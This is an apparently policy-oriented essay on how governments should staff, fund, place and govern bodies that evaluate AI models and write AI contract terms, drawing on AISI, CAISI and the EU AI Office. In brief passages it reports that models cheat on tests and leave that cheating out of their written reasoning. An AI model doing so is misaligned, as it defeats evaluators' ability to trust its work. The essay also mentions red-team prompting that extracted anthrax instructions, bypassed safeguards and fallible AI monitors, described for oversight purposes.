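The Treasury's slow approvals and FedRAMP's queue raise the question of how much freedom the administering bodies should have. Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, tested this in an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, covering 600 procurement officers in 26 districts who bought ordinary goods such as stationery. Before the experiment, a separate government accounts office would pay for a purchase only once the officer had satisfied it, and it could keep asking for more documents.

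The experiment randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group received more autonomy, including a cash float to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounts office could demand. A second could earn bonuses for good value, a third received both changes, and the fourth received neither.

Autonomy alone cut the prices officers paid by about 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. The saving was larger in districts where the accounts office tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall and worked only where the accounts office did not cause such delays, because officers could hardly respond to a reward for good purchasing if someone else controlled when they could buy.

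The experiment is good evidence against making officials wait for approval of decisions they understand, but weaker evidence for letting them set safety terms. A procurement officer can learn the price of printer paper as easily as an accountant can, and a researcher can measure the saving. A city official knows much less than a central evaluator about whether a model's safeguards are adequate, and may never find out that a decision was wrong. A wrong decision may also harm people outside the city.

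Each decision should therefore go to whichever body has the better information. The local office should decide when to start using a system, which staff may use it and whether the office can manage without it. It should be able to order a retest or suspend its own use without asking anyone. The central body should set the minimum safety standard, and an office should need its approval to go below that. To avoid the delays that the Treasury's process caused, the central body should have to answer requests within a fixed time, such as ten working days, and the standard term should stay in force until it does.

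### A help desk, shared inspectors and a power to take over

An official who receives a worrying notice needs advice within hours or days. Specialists at a help desk in the central body could say whether the change looks serious and what to do next. If 300 offices each asked four questions a year and an average question took a day to answer, the desk would need 1,200 working days a year, or about six people. But the calls would not be spread evenly. If a widely used model failed, all 300 offices might call at once, so the central body would have to warn every user before they asked.

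It could do that only if it knew who they were. The National Audit Office suggested an electronic repository of PFI contracts for similar reasons. A register of AI contracts would need to record the underlying model as well as the product, because a city may buy a housing chatbot without knowing which developer's model it runs on. The register should also include free tools and card purchases, which Johnson and colleagues found cities often missed.

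Shared inspectors could do what a help desk cannot do by telephone, such as questioning the supplier's staff or checking a repair. They should generally inspect products and developers instead of individual contracts. If the 300 offices used 40 products, and two inspectors spent two weeks on each product every year, the inspections would take 800 working days a year, the work of about four people. Including the help desk, the 300 offices would need roughly ten specialists. Each office would still have to check how its own staff use the system, for example whether anyone really reviews the model's decisions.

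The template would have to give these inspectors a right of access, since they would not work for the office that signed the contract. It should also let them share their findings with every other user of the product. Otherwise a supplier could settle a problem quietly with the one city that noticed it.

Charging for each call or inspection would be a mistake, because a small office that has to pay to report a suspicion has a reason to keep quiet, even though its report might protect hundreds of others. Suppliers could pay a levy instead, or the central government could fund the service directly.

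Advice and inspection do not help if the local office does not act. The office may depend on the system, fear a dispute or have nobody available. The central body would then need the power to take over part of the contract. There is a precedent in PFI, where banks that had lent to a project could usually step in if the company defaulted. A safety template could give the central body a similar right by making it a party to the contract for this purpose.

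The central body's power to step in should be narrow. Suppose an inspector finds that a supplier's latest update has removed a filter that blocked requests for help with cyberattacks. The central body would tell the office, which would have two working days to suspend the affected function or explain why it should not. If the office did nothing, the central body could suspend that function and manage the repair, while the office would keep control of payment and decide whether to end the contract. In an emergency, the central body could act first, but it would have to give written reasons and let the office or the supplier challenge them quickly.

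Even a narrow power has drawbacks. A local office may stop paying attention if it expects the centre to rescue it, and residents may suffer if a distant official switches off a service they need. The central body should therefore have to help the office keep the service running, perhaps with an older version of the model or a temporary replacement. It should use the power only for severe risks and leave ordinary poor performance to the office that signed the contract.

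## Recruiting and keeping people who can do the work

A help desk and shared inspectors for 300 offices would take about ten specialists, and the central body would need many more to test models and write terms. It would have to hire most of them from the small group of people that developers also recruit from. The UK has hired such specialists by raising pay and relaxing its hiring rules. The US has skilled evaluators but little money to employ more. The EU hires slowly, though its legal powers are strong.

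### The skills needed and the hardest to find

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists the staff the EU AI Office wants for enforcing the AI Act: technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals. The technology specialists cover ten fields, including model testing, security, auditing and particular dangers such as biological weapons. The Office wants lawyers who have worked on regulation and investigations. A body that also wrote template contracts would need some who have negotiated commercial terms and seen them fail.

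| Staff | Main work | Difficulty of hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineers | Build tests, improve the tools a model uses in them, detect cheating | Very hard: developers want the same people |
| Biology, chemistry and cyber specialists | Judge whether a model's help would matter in a real attack | Hard: few also understand AI, and some posts need security clearance |
| Security engineers | Check how a company protects its models and watches its own agents | Hard: the whole technology industry employs them |
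| Auditors of organisations | Question staff and compare a company's records with its promises | Moderate: banking and accountancy train many, but few know AI |
| Contract lawyers | Draft and update the template, advise on breaches | Easier: governments already employ many |

Evaluation engineers are probably the hardest staff to hire in any number, because developers pay so much. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) reports that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages. Biologists who understand AI may be rarer, but governments already employ experts on weapons and disease who could learn to work with evaluators. CAISI borrows specialists from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

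People who can lead such teams are even scarcer. The EU's AI safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. The Commission then appointed an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Applications for the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. About 19 months later, the Commission announced that it had chosen the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

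### Staff and money at the three evaluators

AISI is by far the largest of the three specialist teams. In August 2025 it had about 250 employees, about 90 of them technical. According to AISI's *About*, it now has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the October 2026 Budget promised it another £120 million. If AISI spent that evenly over three years, for example, its annual budget would rise to £106 million.

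CAISSI received $10 million for the 2026 financial year, as it did in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. The loan is a poor way to fund permanent posts because it covers only two years. Transformer therefore puts the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting half of the loan.

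The loan largely explains why published comparisons of the two budgets differ. Transformer wrote in July that AISI had almost six times CAISSI's funding. In November, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. At $1.33 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.8 times $10 million. Transformer's comparison therefore includes half the loan and the Associated Press's leaves it out, with some rounding. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* compares the $10 million with £360 million of British backing, a ratio of nearly 50, but the £360 million is far more than AISI receives in a year.

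The AI Office is large, but most of its staff work outside the AI safety team. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counts 145 staff in July 2026, with 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the safety team at 36. The Commission told Parliament in June that the team had over 40 people, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

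AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion of 38 people as already under way. Soares reports that the posts still depended on the 2027 budget. In its recruitment notice, the Commission expects to offer about 40 contract jobs during 2027 but reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units needed at least 200 people between them. Even if all 38 new people joined those two units, the units would have 110 people in total.

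| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 250 in August 2025; over 100 technical staff in 2026 | Less than a third of AISI's in July 2026 | 145 in July 2026, about 72 of them in safety and compliance |
| Who may apply | Almost all nationalities for technical roles | US citizens | EU citizens |
| Vacancies in late 2026 | No technical roles listed in November | None in any of six teams on 30 September | About 40 contract posts planned for 2027 |

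The NIST careers page lists every CAISSI team as "not hiring at this time", including those that test cyber and biological capabilities, though one team takes on researchers through a fellowship programme run by the National Academies. AISI's lack of technical vacancies may be temporary, since its new funding has only just been announced, but CAISSI has no comparable increase coming.

### How many people the American budgets would pay for

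A simple formula gives a rough idea of what different budgets could do:

*N* = *sB* / *c*

where *N* is the number of staff, *B* is the annual budget, *s* is the share spent on staff and *c* is the yearly cost of each person, including pension and insurance. In the table, half the budget goes on staff and each costs $250,000. These assumptions are illustrative and do not come from CAISSI's accounts. The last column divides the staff among the fifty lines of examination in Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan (five developers, five domains and two kinds of examination).

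| Annual budget | Staff | Staff per line of examination |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20 | 0.4 |
| $20 million | 40 | 0.8 |
| $100 million | 200 | 4 |

With a $10 million budget, each person would have to cover two or three lines of work, such as biological testing at three different companies, and nobody would be free to advise the offices that sign contracts. With $20 million, the help desk and inspections would need ten people, a quarter of the staff. Only the $100 million budget comes close to supporting continuous examination of every developer.

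The number of people the body could employ depends heavily on *c*, the cost per person. If it had to pay $500,000 a person to compete for engineers, a $100 million budget, half of it spent on staff, would employ 100 people instead of 200. AISI's figures suggest that $250,000 is not too low. If AISI also spends half its £66 million on staff, that comes to about £132,000, or $176,000, for each of its 250 employees. But American technical salaries are higher, and AISI's average includes administrators.

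H.R. 9363, the bill to give CAISSI a permanent legal basis, would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a House hearing in July that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. He had offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrawn it. Transformer reports that a House rule currently prevents such a bill from authorising more than $20 million. Even if the bill passed, the center would receive the money only if Congress appropriated it each year.

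### How the UK competes with the developers

AISI has advertised technical packages of up to £145,000 (about $193,000), which is high for the British civil service but less than a fifth of a $1 million package at a developer. According to AISI's *Careers*, the total combines a base salary with a "technical talent allowance" that staff can spend as they like. The allowance lets AISI pay engineers more without raising base salaries. It also keeps pension costs down, because AISI contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary only. If £70,000 of a £145,000 package were base salary, AISI would contribute about £20,000, compared with £42,000 if all of it were.

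AI Office salaries in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax. According to Transformer, hiring took several months, and some candidates took other jobs while waiting. The Office also faced political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Applicants for the new posts must take a general EU selection test and know two EU languages, but neither requirement tests whether they can evaluate a model.

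AISI obtained an exemption from the usual British civil service hiring procedure. People in its field normally start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service appointments, can waive the legal requirement for fair and open competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 it began to approve whole classes of AISI jobs in advance, instead of considering each appointment. AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, interview candidates on technical skill and behaviour, and report how it used the exemption. The Commission later allowed more such appointments and extended the method to other organisations.

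Open competition exists partly to stop officials from giving jobs to their friends, and that risk is greater in a small field where people know each other. The Commission publishes the senior exceptions, which is a sensible safeguard. A central body elsewhere could copy the whole arrangement without a new AI law if its civil service regulator had a similar power.

Nationality rules matter almost as much as speed. Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco. Nationality rules would have prevented the AI Office from hiring him. But a foreign recruit may not be able to do secret work. The usual British security clearances require two or more years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires at least ten. An evaluator that hires from abroad therefore has to plan which tests those recruits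 can run.

Some people will accept less money for work they consider important. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI and eventually became its chief scientist. Josh Engels, another DeepMind safety researcher, turned down Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 to join the nonprofit evaluator METR, according to DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026). These cases show that a public-interest employer can attract excellent people, but not how many. They also suggest that a government evaluator competes with nonprofits for the most public-spirited researchers, and nonprofits can set pay and hiring rules more freely.

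### Departures and tours of duty

AISI lost several of its senior people in 2026. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he left to return to California for family reasons, and calls AISI his favourite job to date. He also writes that government gave AISI more freedom as it produced results, so his departure is not evidence that bureaucracy drove him out. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time roles at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is from AISI's new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who replaced the interim director it had in the summer.

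A departing leader may take colleagues along. Irving and two members of AISI's alignment team founded Resolution, a nonprofit that researches how to align AI systems with human intentions, and more of the team planned to follow. The team had run a £30 million research fund. Resolution hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, ten to fifteen times what CAISSI receives in a year, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders admit that the field already has too few experienced researchers and that their own hiring may add to the shortage. The researchers are still working on safety, but government can no longer assign them to an urgent test.

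CAISI has had less continuity in its leadership. In April, the White House removed one director within days of his appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since run the center as well.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, would recruit experts for limited "tours of duty" in government. He told Congress that they could easily earn more in the private sector, and that even temporary recruitment needs more money. An engineer who would never choose a government career might accept two years of lower pay for interesting work and access to secret information. Short tours also bring in people who know how developers currently build models, which a permanent official may not know after five years away from the industry.

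But every new recruit takes time to learn the job. Suppose someone contributes nothing for the first *L* years and works at full strength until leaving after *T* years. The average share of staff who are fully productive is then

1 − *L*/*T*

With 40 staff and a learning period of six months, the results are:

| Average stay | Hires needed each year | Fully productive staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40 | 20 |
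| 2 years | 20 | 30 |
| 5 years | 8 | 36 |

New staff usually do some useful work from the start, so the table overstates the loss. It also leaves out the time that experienced staff spend on interviewing and training. With two-year tours, a team that needed a month of staff time for each hire would spend 20 person-months a year on recruitment alone.

Short tours suit some jobs better than others. An engineer can spend a year improving cyber tests and leave behind code that the next engineer can use. AISI already publishes many of its testing tools, so knowledge of their design does not depend on one employee. A contract lawyer should stay longer, because a clause written this year may cause a dispute three years later, and someone will then need to know what it was meant to do. Auditors should also stay longer, because they get better at examining a company as they learn how its managers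 make decisions. The EU's new posts start with one-year contracts and can last six years at most, which is long enough for most of this work if the Office renews them.

The central body should therefore keep a permanent core of managers, lawyers and auditors and use tours mainly for technical specialists. It could overlap each tour with the next by two or three months and keep a written record of failed tests as well as successful ones. Former leaders can also help part-time. Leung became AISI's vice-chair and Irving planned to remain an adviser, so AISI can still consult both, although neither will supervise daily work.

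The evaluator can also get temporary staff through secondments, in which people work there while remaining employees of another organisation. A cyber specialist from an intelligence agency can bring a security clearance and knowledge that is hard to buy. An academic can return to a university with a better idea of which research government needs. A secondee from a frontier developer would know even more, but would be helping to judge their own employer or one of its direct competitors. The evaluator can instead learn from developers' staff in meetings, without giving them access to its tests.

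### Moving between evaluators and developers

Public evaluators depend on people who used to work for developers. Irving had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Leung had worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, CAISSI's head of AI safety, led alignment work at OpenAI, and the AI Office hired a safety specialist from Google. Banning such recruits would exclude many of the people who know where a company might hide a weak test.

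Officials who used to work at a company they now evaluate may own shares in it, have close friends there or bear a grudge. Officials may also be reluctant to criticise a company they hope to work for later. An official who earns $200,000 and expects a $1 million offer has a strong financial reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there ever mentions a job.

The simplest rule for new recruits is to make them sell their shares and keep them away from their former employer's models for a period, such as two years. Because there are only about five developers, this rule can leave the evaluator short of staff. If it has eight cyber specialists and three came from the same company, only five can test that company's models. The evaluator should therefore try to recruit from several developers, universities and security firms, even if one company offers a better supply of candidates.

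Rules for people who leave are harder to write. A one-year ban on working for any developer would protect the evaluator from conflicts of interest, but it could cost an engineer $1 million in lost earnings and deter good applicants. The evaluator could instead pay departing staff during a shorter ban, though frequent turnover would make this more expensive. With 40 staff on two-year tours, about 20 would leave each year. If ten of them joined developers and each received $125,000 during a six-month wait, the evaluator would pay $1.25 million a year, an eighth of a $10 million staff budget. If staff stayed five years and the same proportion joined developers, it would pay $500,000 a year.

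A cheaper rule would require officials to report any job discussion with a developer immediately and stop work on that company's case. It would also bar officials who leave from contacting former colleagues on the company's behalf. This would not stop someone from being lenient in the hope of a future offer, so a second team with no dealings with the company should check important findings. The Commission says its new posts carry conflict-of-interest rules, but its recruitment notice does not specify them.

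Outside experts and donors can create conflicts of interest too. Scale AI built a chemistry test called DualChem with CAISSI, which FedScoop describes as an aid for agencies judging the risks of AI models. Such partnerships give a small evaluator access to experts it cannot afford to hire. But Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in 2025. CAISSI needs its own chemists and statisticians to decide whether a partner's test is fair to every company.

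Some money comes directly from developers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI created, and a charity helps administer the grant. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving a British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Neither contribution pays the salaries of the people who evaluate those companies. A central body should keep it that way, because a specialist whose job depended on OpenAI's next grant would find it harder to report a serious fault in OpenAI's model.

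### What a competent official is worth

The best evidence that competence improves results comes from ordinary government purchasing. Decarolis, Giuffrida, Iossa and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied US federal offices that buy services and construction work, combining records of how contracts turned out with survey measures of each office's competence.

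Simply comparing good and bad offices could mislead, because an agency might give its best office the hardest contracts. The researchers therefore used deaths among certain employees, which can change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts. They found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the benefit, which suggests that an agency can lose more than one person's skill when an established team breaks up.

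This supports spending more on the people who administer AI contracts. Suppose a specialist costs $250,000 a year and works on contracts worth $100 million. Preventing overruns of 0.25 per cent would cover that cost. The study is weaker evidence about safety, because a neglected safeguard is harder to observe than a late building. It also does not show that a strong central team can make up for weak local offices, since it measured competence in the offices that managed the contracts.

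The evidence for evaluators is less direct. AISI has far more staff than CAISSI, and developers have publicly credited it with finding vulnerabilities in their newest models. But AISI also differs in its freedom to publish and its influence within government, so staffing may not fully explain the difference in their results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that shortages of staff and money hampered the Office's enforcement in the EU, which suggests that legal powers are not enough without people who know how to use them.

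### How far AI can replace the missing staff

Automation already lets small teams do work that would once have taken many people. In an exercise The New York Times observed, four AISI experts used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. AI agents can now write test software, run experiments and sort through the results. Resolution's founders consider automated experiments practical because coding agents have improved quickly since late 2025.

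The saving depends on how much of the job still needs a person. If AI can speed up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *k*, the whole team's output rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*k*)

If AI makes 70 per cent of an evaluator's work ten times faster, the evaluator can do 2.7 times as much, so 20 people could do the work of 54. Even if AI did that 70 per cent instantly, each evaluator could do only 3.3 times as much, because people would still have to do the rest. That includes choosing which dangers to test, questioning a company's managers and deciding whether to recommend suspension.

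Resolution's founders wrote in June 2026 that models still lacked the best researchers' judgement about which experiments to run, and would make some mistakes that are very hard to catch. Models are improving quickly and may soon gain that judgement, but their mistakes could become even harder to catch, because a more capable model can produce a more convincing wrong answer. AI may therefore reduce the need for junior engineers sooner than for senior ones, who are the hardest to hire.

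The best tools for this work are often the developers' own models, but a company's current model might share blind spots with the next model it is used to evaluate. The developer might also see secret test questions if they passed through its servers, and it could change or withdraw the tool during an investigation. AISI found that models often left their own cheating out of their written reasoning, which is another reason not to trust a model's assessment of related models.

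An evaluator can reduce these risks by using models from several companies and running open-weight models on its own computers for the most sensitive tests. It also has to measure how often its AI reviewers fail. Suppose 200 test transcripts contain a serious violation and an AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of them, or 20. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would leave only two undetected if its errors were independent of the first's, but all 20 if it missed exactly the same ones.

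Staff can find out which is closer to the truth by planting violations and seeing which ones both reviewers miss. Reading approved transcripts at random would be much less efficient. If both reviewers had missed 20 violations, a person who read 500 of the approved transcripts would expect to find only one.

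## Where the body should sit and who should control it

An evaluator with excellent staff can still fail if politicians decide what it may publish and nobody has to take its advice. CAISI, the American evaluator, had both problems in 2026. A government that wants a central body therefore has to decide where to put it and how much control ministers should have over it.

### Four places to put an evaluator

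| Place | Access to developers | Independence | Speed | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry (AISI) | Voluntary, with ministers' influence behind it | Ministers can replace the head or change the task | Quick to set up and redirect | Flexible if government grants exemptions |
| Standards agency (CAISSI) | Voluntary, through an agency that companies already work with | A scientific culture, but little legal protection | Quick tests, slow standards | Ordinary public pay unless the legislature makes an exception |
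| Independent agency created by statute | Whatever the statute grants | Strongest on paper | Slow to create | Can have its own pay scale and offer stable careers |
| Regulator with enforcement powers (EU AI Office) | Compulsory | Depends on who appoints the head | Slower to act, because companies can contest its decisions | Suits lawyers and auditors; some engineers prefer research |

Companies tend to be more candid with people who cannot fine them. An engineer might show a visiting tester an unfinished safeguard, but the company would probably let its lawyers decide what a regulator sees. However, a regulator can demand access and keep it even if its relationship with the company deteriorates.

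Statutory independence is less secure in the United States than it sounds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of the consumer finance regulator. In 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although its statute allows removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, now helps lead a White House task force on AI.

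New bodies also take time to build. New York's governor first signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the office that administers it made its first full-time hire nine months later. AISI, which needed no statute, started much faster.

### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced him.

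When the center announced three new testing agreements on 5 May, it had already renegotiated its older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described the new agreements, and did not explain why.

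The executive order of 2 June gave an important part of the testing to other agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, and it let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The same month, officials told the center to stop publishing its reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described this as a pause while the administration carried out the order.

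The pause continued after at least part of that work was done. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the voluntary testing framework the order required was ready by 1 August. The center was still not publishing in November. The White House would not say whether it would release the framework.

Some of the objections came from the president's own party. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter of 30 June in which Budd, a North Carolina Republican, argued that published tests help researchers and companies. He also pointed out that, in its reports on DeepSeek, the center had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

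On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center seems to have tested the model at issue a few days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. The outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president, including former AI adviser David Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

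Accounts differ on the reason for the order. Some stress that another company had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), citing the news agency UPI, connects the order to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A published evaluation would have let outsiders judge whether the model was dangerous enough to justify the order, whatever the officials' motives.

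Fall resigned three months into the job. The Commerce Department gave no reason and made Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, acting director. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

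### Political interference or more influence

Critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House will politicize the center's work and officials will alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News.

The center's place inside NIST had protected it very little. The White House removed its director and the administration stopped its reports, even though the center was formally two levels below the White House, in an agency within a department. That distance also helped limit its role in the export-control decision. A body with so little independence may lose less by moving closer to the White House than its critics suppose.

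An informal arrangement is still a poor way to give the White House control of the center. If the president formally put the center under a named White House official, Congress would know whom to question about a missing report. If the president only makes an informal request, the Commerce Secretary remains officially responsible while someone else may give the instructions.

The evidence for interference is also stronger so far than the evidence for influence. Officials have removed a director and halted publication, but the center's budget has not increased since. However, nobody has shown that officials changed a test result.

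AISI shows that an evaluator can be close to the government's leaders and still speak publicly. It has no statutory powers, but it advises on regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Until September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. AISI has still published unflattering findings about leading models and an account of its own failed exercise.

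The comparison has limits. Most of the models AISI tests come from American companies, so a British minister has less reason than an American one to worry that a bad report will hurt a national champion, although both governments want the companies' investment. AISI is also free to publish only because ministers allow it, and a new government could end that freedom without asking Parliament.

### One state as buyer, promoter and judge

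The US government buys AI, promotes the companies that make it, and evaluates its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar mix of roles in nuclear power. From the 1950s it promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and critics accused it of being too lenient. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave the safety work to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In AI, a department's role can distort its judgements in either direction. A department that promotes the industry wants mild verdicts on American models, while one fighting with a supplier may want a harsh verdict on it. The Commerce Department's mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. The Super Intelligence Force's task is to keep America ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force's leaders include Emil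 Michael, who conducted the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic.

The task force also wants to check the companies' claims. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that government should not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards, while officials could still verify and enforce compliance. But he described the overall goal as continuing to win, responsibly. If a test suggested delaying an American model while a Chinese competitor was catching up, the same small group would have to choose between its two aims.

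Moving the evaluator to another department would replace one conflict of interest with another. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War and State. Energy has national security expertise, but it is also a partner of AI companies through a supercomputing agreement. War is a large customer of AI companies and has been in court against one of them. State has diplomatic expertise, but part of its job is to advance American commercial interests abroad. The EU's AI Office has similarly mixed roles, since it both promotes European AI and enforces the AI Act.

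Dependence on voluntary access creates a different conflict. Suppose a critical report is worth *v* to the public, future access to the developer is worth *A*, and the developer would end that access with probability *q* if the report came out. An evaluator that weighs both will publish only if

*v* > *qA*

An evaluator that values future access four times as much as publishing a report should keep quiet whenever it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that publishing will end its access. It may reason this way in good faith each time and never publish anything important. Compulsory access reduces that chance to zero.

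CAISI's public record fits this pattern, though patriotism could also explain it. The reports Budd praised concern Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so no developer could punish CAISI by refusing access. AISI is a partial counterexample, because it depends on the same American companies and has still reported that their models cheat. But AISI is a valuable partner for those companies, and refusing it would make them look bad. They could more easily refuse a smaller evaluator that had published nothing for months.

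### Whether the evaluator should write the contracts

A body that tests models knows which contract promises are testable. A purchasing lawyer might require "robust" safeguards, but no test could show whether the developer had complied. An evaluator would ask how long the safeguards must withstand a skilled attacker, with which tools, and on which subjects. It would also notice early when a test had become too easy, and could replace it in the contract.

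But a body that writes a widely used contract term has a motive to believe that the term works. Suppose the central body designs a safeguard test, 300 offices sign a template that includes it, and a new attack then gets past a compliant product in ten minutes. Publishing the result would expose a mistake in 300 contracts, so the body might be tempted to call the attack unrealistic. The British Treasury was slow to fix an unworkable change procedure in its own standard contracts. The central body might also write terms mainly about the risks it already measures well, such as cyberattacks, and neglect a company's internal practices.

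Some safety agencies both test products and set standards. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Insurers fund a separate institute that runs its own crash tests. In 2012 it introduced a test for a type of collision that the federal tests did not cover, and eight of the first eleven cars received one of its two lowest ratings. The federal standards were useful, but an outside tester revealed this gap in them.

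A reasonable division would let the purchasing agency write the legal terms and the evaluator write the technical schedule. The evaluator could refuse to approve any term it could not test. A third body, such as the Government Accountability Office in the US or the National Audit Office in the UK, would periodically check whether the terms worked. It should choose for itself which terms to examine, and hire testers who had not worked on the template.

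Two separate sets of findings would also allow an estimate of what both teams had missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals that they catch and release twice. If the evaluator finds *n*₁ failures, the outside team finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

If one team lists 20 failures, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25 different failures, so about five remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher if both teams used similar tests, because they would tend to find the same failures and miss the same ones.

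### H.R. 9363, a move out of NIST, and New York's office

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | New York's DIGIT office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside NIST | In the Commerce Department, outside NIST | Inside the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Power over developers | None | Licenses private verifiers | Makes rules and receives compulsory reports |
| Funding | Up to $20 million a year, if Congress appropriates it | Up to $100 million a year, on the same condition | A levy on large developers |
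| Position in late 2026 | Through committee; no floor vote by mid-September | Split into separate bills | Registration open; law in force on 1 January 2027 |

Congress has never formally authorised CAISSI. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do so for five years. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) leaves most of the center's weaknesses in place. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term. Testing agreements would remain voluntary, and the director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. The Secretary could hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal pay scale and pay them up to the vice-president's salary.

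The bill's best provision would give the director a place in every White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That might have brought the center into the export-control decision, but it would not have saved Burns's job or ensured that the reports continued.

A confidentiality clause could cause problems for the central-body proposal. The center could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities. These limits should make developers more candid, but if the center learned from a company's records that a safeguard had failed, a state regulator could not act on that information. A city that suspended its own use of the product could argue that a customer's decision is not regulation,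 though the clause's text leaves this unclear. The confidentiality rules might also stop the city from finding out about the failure.

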